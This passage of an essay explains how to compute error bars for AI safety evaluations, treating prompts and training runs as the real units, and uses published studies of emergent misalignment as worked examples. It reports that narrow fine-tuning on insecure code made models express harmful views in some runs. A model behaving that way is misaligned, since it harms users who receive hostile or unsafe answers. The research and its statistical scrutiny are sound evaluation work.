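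The correlation *r* depends on how much the chance of a harmful answer varies between prompts. It is 0 if every prompt has the same chance, one third if the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 1 if each prompt either always gets a harmful answer or never does.

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total answers | Worth in independent answers, if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
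| 50 | 10 | 500 | 135 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 163 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 166 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,351 |

If answers to the same prompt have an intraclass correlation of 0.3, then answers to 50 prompts can't give more information about the overall average than 167 independent answers would (50/0.3), however many are collected. Spreading 5,000 answers over 500 prompts instead of 50 makes them about eight times as informative. Repeated answers are still useful for other purposes, such as estimating how often a persistent attacker succeeds on one prompt.

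Researchers in other fields have long warned against counting repeated measurements as independent. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites Stuart Hurlbert's term for one form of this error, "sacrificial pseudoreplication". The standard advice for AI testing, from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), is to average the answers to each question and then calculate the standard error from those averages. If some questions are related, for instance because they are about the same passage of text, the tester should treat each related group as a cluster and use a formula that allows for correlation within it.

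Miller shows how much this matters using real results from Anthropic's models. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On a test with 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. That implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same question, so 0.3 is a realistic value.

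When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the difference between their scores on each question and then averaging those differences. Much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Miller also warns against reducing noise by making a model always give its most likely answer. A model that gets a question right 60% of the time would then get it right every time. This may increase the noise between questions, and it changes the behaviour under study.

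These corrections work best with plenty of data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that standard errors like Miller's suit benchmarks with thousands of questions but are inadequate for small, specialized ones. Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about 50 clusters and say that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. The attack tests with 14 or 40 scenarios are below that minimum, so even a corrected error bar for them could be too narrow.

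*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites a count in which only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. Large benchmarks need tests too. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, examined a ranking of nine models on 14,042 exam questions and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models weren't statistically significant. Chandrahas calls three an upper limit because comparing the models question by question would be more sensitive. But that assumes the questions are independent. If related questions tend to have similar results, more than three of the gaps could be non-significant.

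### This test, or tests like it

Differences between prompts should count as uncertainty when the tester wants to estimate what NIST calls generalized accuracy, but not when the tester wants to estimate benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST AI 800-3).

Let *B* be the variance between questions in the model's chance of failing, and *W* the average variance between answers to the same question. With *n* questions and *K* answers to each,

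squared standard error for these questions = *W*/(*nK*),

squared standard error for similar questions = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nK*).

More answers per prompt shrink *W*/(*nK*) but leave *B*/*n* unchanged. In the example with 50 prompts and 5,000 answers, the failure rate is 10% ± 0.7 points on these prompts and 10% ± 4.6 points on similar ones. If a second model failed 12% of the time, with the same correlation between answers to the same prompt, it would be clearly worse on these 50 prompts. On similar prompts, the 2-point gap could easily be due to which prompts were sampled, unless the two models tended to fail on the same prompts and the tester compared them prompt by prompt.

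An evaluator can also err by being too cautious. NIST notes that the simplest method, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues recommend a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On results from 22 models and three benchmarks, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions about the data. The difficulty estimates can also reveal odd questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

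In safety testing, accuracy on fixed questions is the right quantity for checking that an update hasn't brought back known failures. A claim about what users will encounter needs generalized accuracy, and even that works only if the test prompts resemble a random sample of what users send. It is often unclear which quantity published error bars refer to. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* quotes Anthropic's description of some of its error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". If that means resampling the answers while keeping the same problems, those error bars apply only to accuracy on the fixed questions.

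Error bars don't correct for a biased choice of prompts. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes it express harmful views on unrelated subjects. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked afterwards, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Collecting more answers to the eight questions would only have made the 20% estimate more precise.

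### One training run is one observation

Research on emergent misalignment also shows why the unit sometimes has to be larger than a prompt. A claim that a training method makes models unsafe is about all the models the method could produce. A number called the *seed* fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so training again with another seed gives a different model. A researcher who trains one model and scores a million of its answers learns a lot about that model but has only one observation of the method.

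Suppose a model trained with an old method fails on 10% of 10,000 independent test requests and a model trained with a new method fails on 8%. The difference is five times its standard error, calculated across requests. But if failure rates vary between training runs of the same method with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and the new method may be no better. Reducing this standard error to 1 point would take eight training runs of each method, and more test requests wouldn't help.

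*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in 12 open models, using two seeds for each, and scored over a million answers. Three models became significantly more misaligned with one seed but not with the other.

| Increase in misalignment (10-point scale) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
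| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Someone who had trained Llama-3.1-70B only once could have reported either that emergent misalignment occurs in this model or that they found no good evidence of it. How common the effect seems also depends on how we combine the runs. It appeared in 7 of 24 comparisons (29%), in at least one comparison for 5 of the 12 models (42%), and in both comparisons for 2 models (17%). Schreiber and Goldstein use the 17% to argue that the effect is "far from universal". That is fair if a model counts only when the effect appears in both comparisons, but the 42% is more relevant to a developer worried about a single bad run.

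Counting runs also shows that some of the other conclusions rest on little data. Schreiber and Goldstein report that stopping the training early avoided misalignment, with little loss of task performance, in 71% of cases, or five of seven. They also find a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the strength of the effect, based on 13 models. They had to take GPT-4o's size from an outside estimate, and two of the three largest models are versions of the same DeepSeek model.

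### When the unit changes a published result

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) lists the unit behind each measurement, which few papers do. The experiments used one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf looked for a pattern in its internal activity that separates reckless speakers from cautious ones, and tested whether this pattern causes emergent misalignment. Each distinct prompt, with its paraphrases and all the answers to it, counts as one unit of analysis.

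| Part of the study | Scored answers | Distinct prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the first training step | 5,200 | 8 |
| Blocking or adding the pattern | 2,100 | 83 |
| Spreading bad advice over several fields | 670 per trained model | 52 |

If answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, the 5,200 answers in the first row would be worth about 27 independent ones.

The main effect was so large that the choice of unit made no difference to the conclusion. Blocking the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero on all 83 prompts, while blocking a random pattern left them at 27.5%.

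The unit did matter for two weaker results. Nadaf kept training from changing certain parts of the model's weights, which seemed to reduce misalignment. Treating all 195 test items as independent gave a p-value of 0.033, and grouping them into 75 prompts gave 0.052. The estimated effect was slightly larger by prompt, and the evidence is modest either way, so it would be wrong to call this a reversal just because the p-values are on either side of 0.05.

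The second change is more important. Nadaf tested whether removing the misalignment could leave intact the model's ability to portray a bad character. When each test item was counted separately, the results seemed to show that any such selective effect was too small to matter. When items were grouped by prompt, the interval was too wide to support that conclusion, and Nadaf could say only that the test had not found a selective effect. This error is dangerous in safety work because a tester who counts repeated answers as independent may report that a risk is negligible when the data can't rule it out.

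Nadaf also points out that resampling prompts keeps the trained models fixed, so it can't show how much the result would change if someone trained them again. For one comparison between trained models, Nadaf therefore estimated the variation between runs as well. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.2, compared with an effect of 12.6 on the same scale, so a few runs were plenty. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, by contrast, results from the two seeds often differed by about as much as the smaller effects. Researchers can't tell how large this variation is relative to their effect without training at least twice.

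Repeating the training on the same data has limits too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Several runs on one dataset may therefore show what that dataset does, but not that insecure code in general has the same effect. Nadaf replies that one such property, the length of the answers, affected attempts to repair the models but doesn't explain the original misalignment. Nadaf's results come from a single model, though, and more seeds wouldn't show whether they hold for other models.

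One training run is enough to measure how safe a single released model is, because users will encounter only that model. The right quantity is its failure rate on a good sample of prompts. A developer needs several runs to claim that a new training method made the model safer, or that the next model trained the same way will be as safe.
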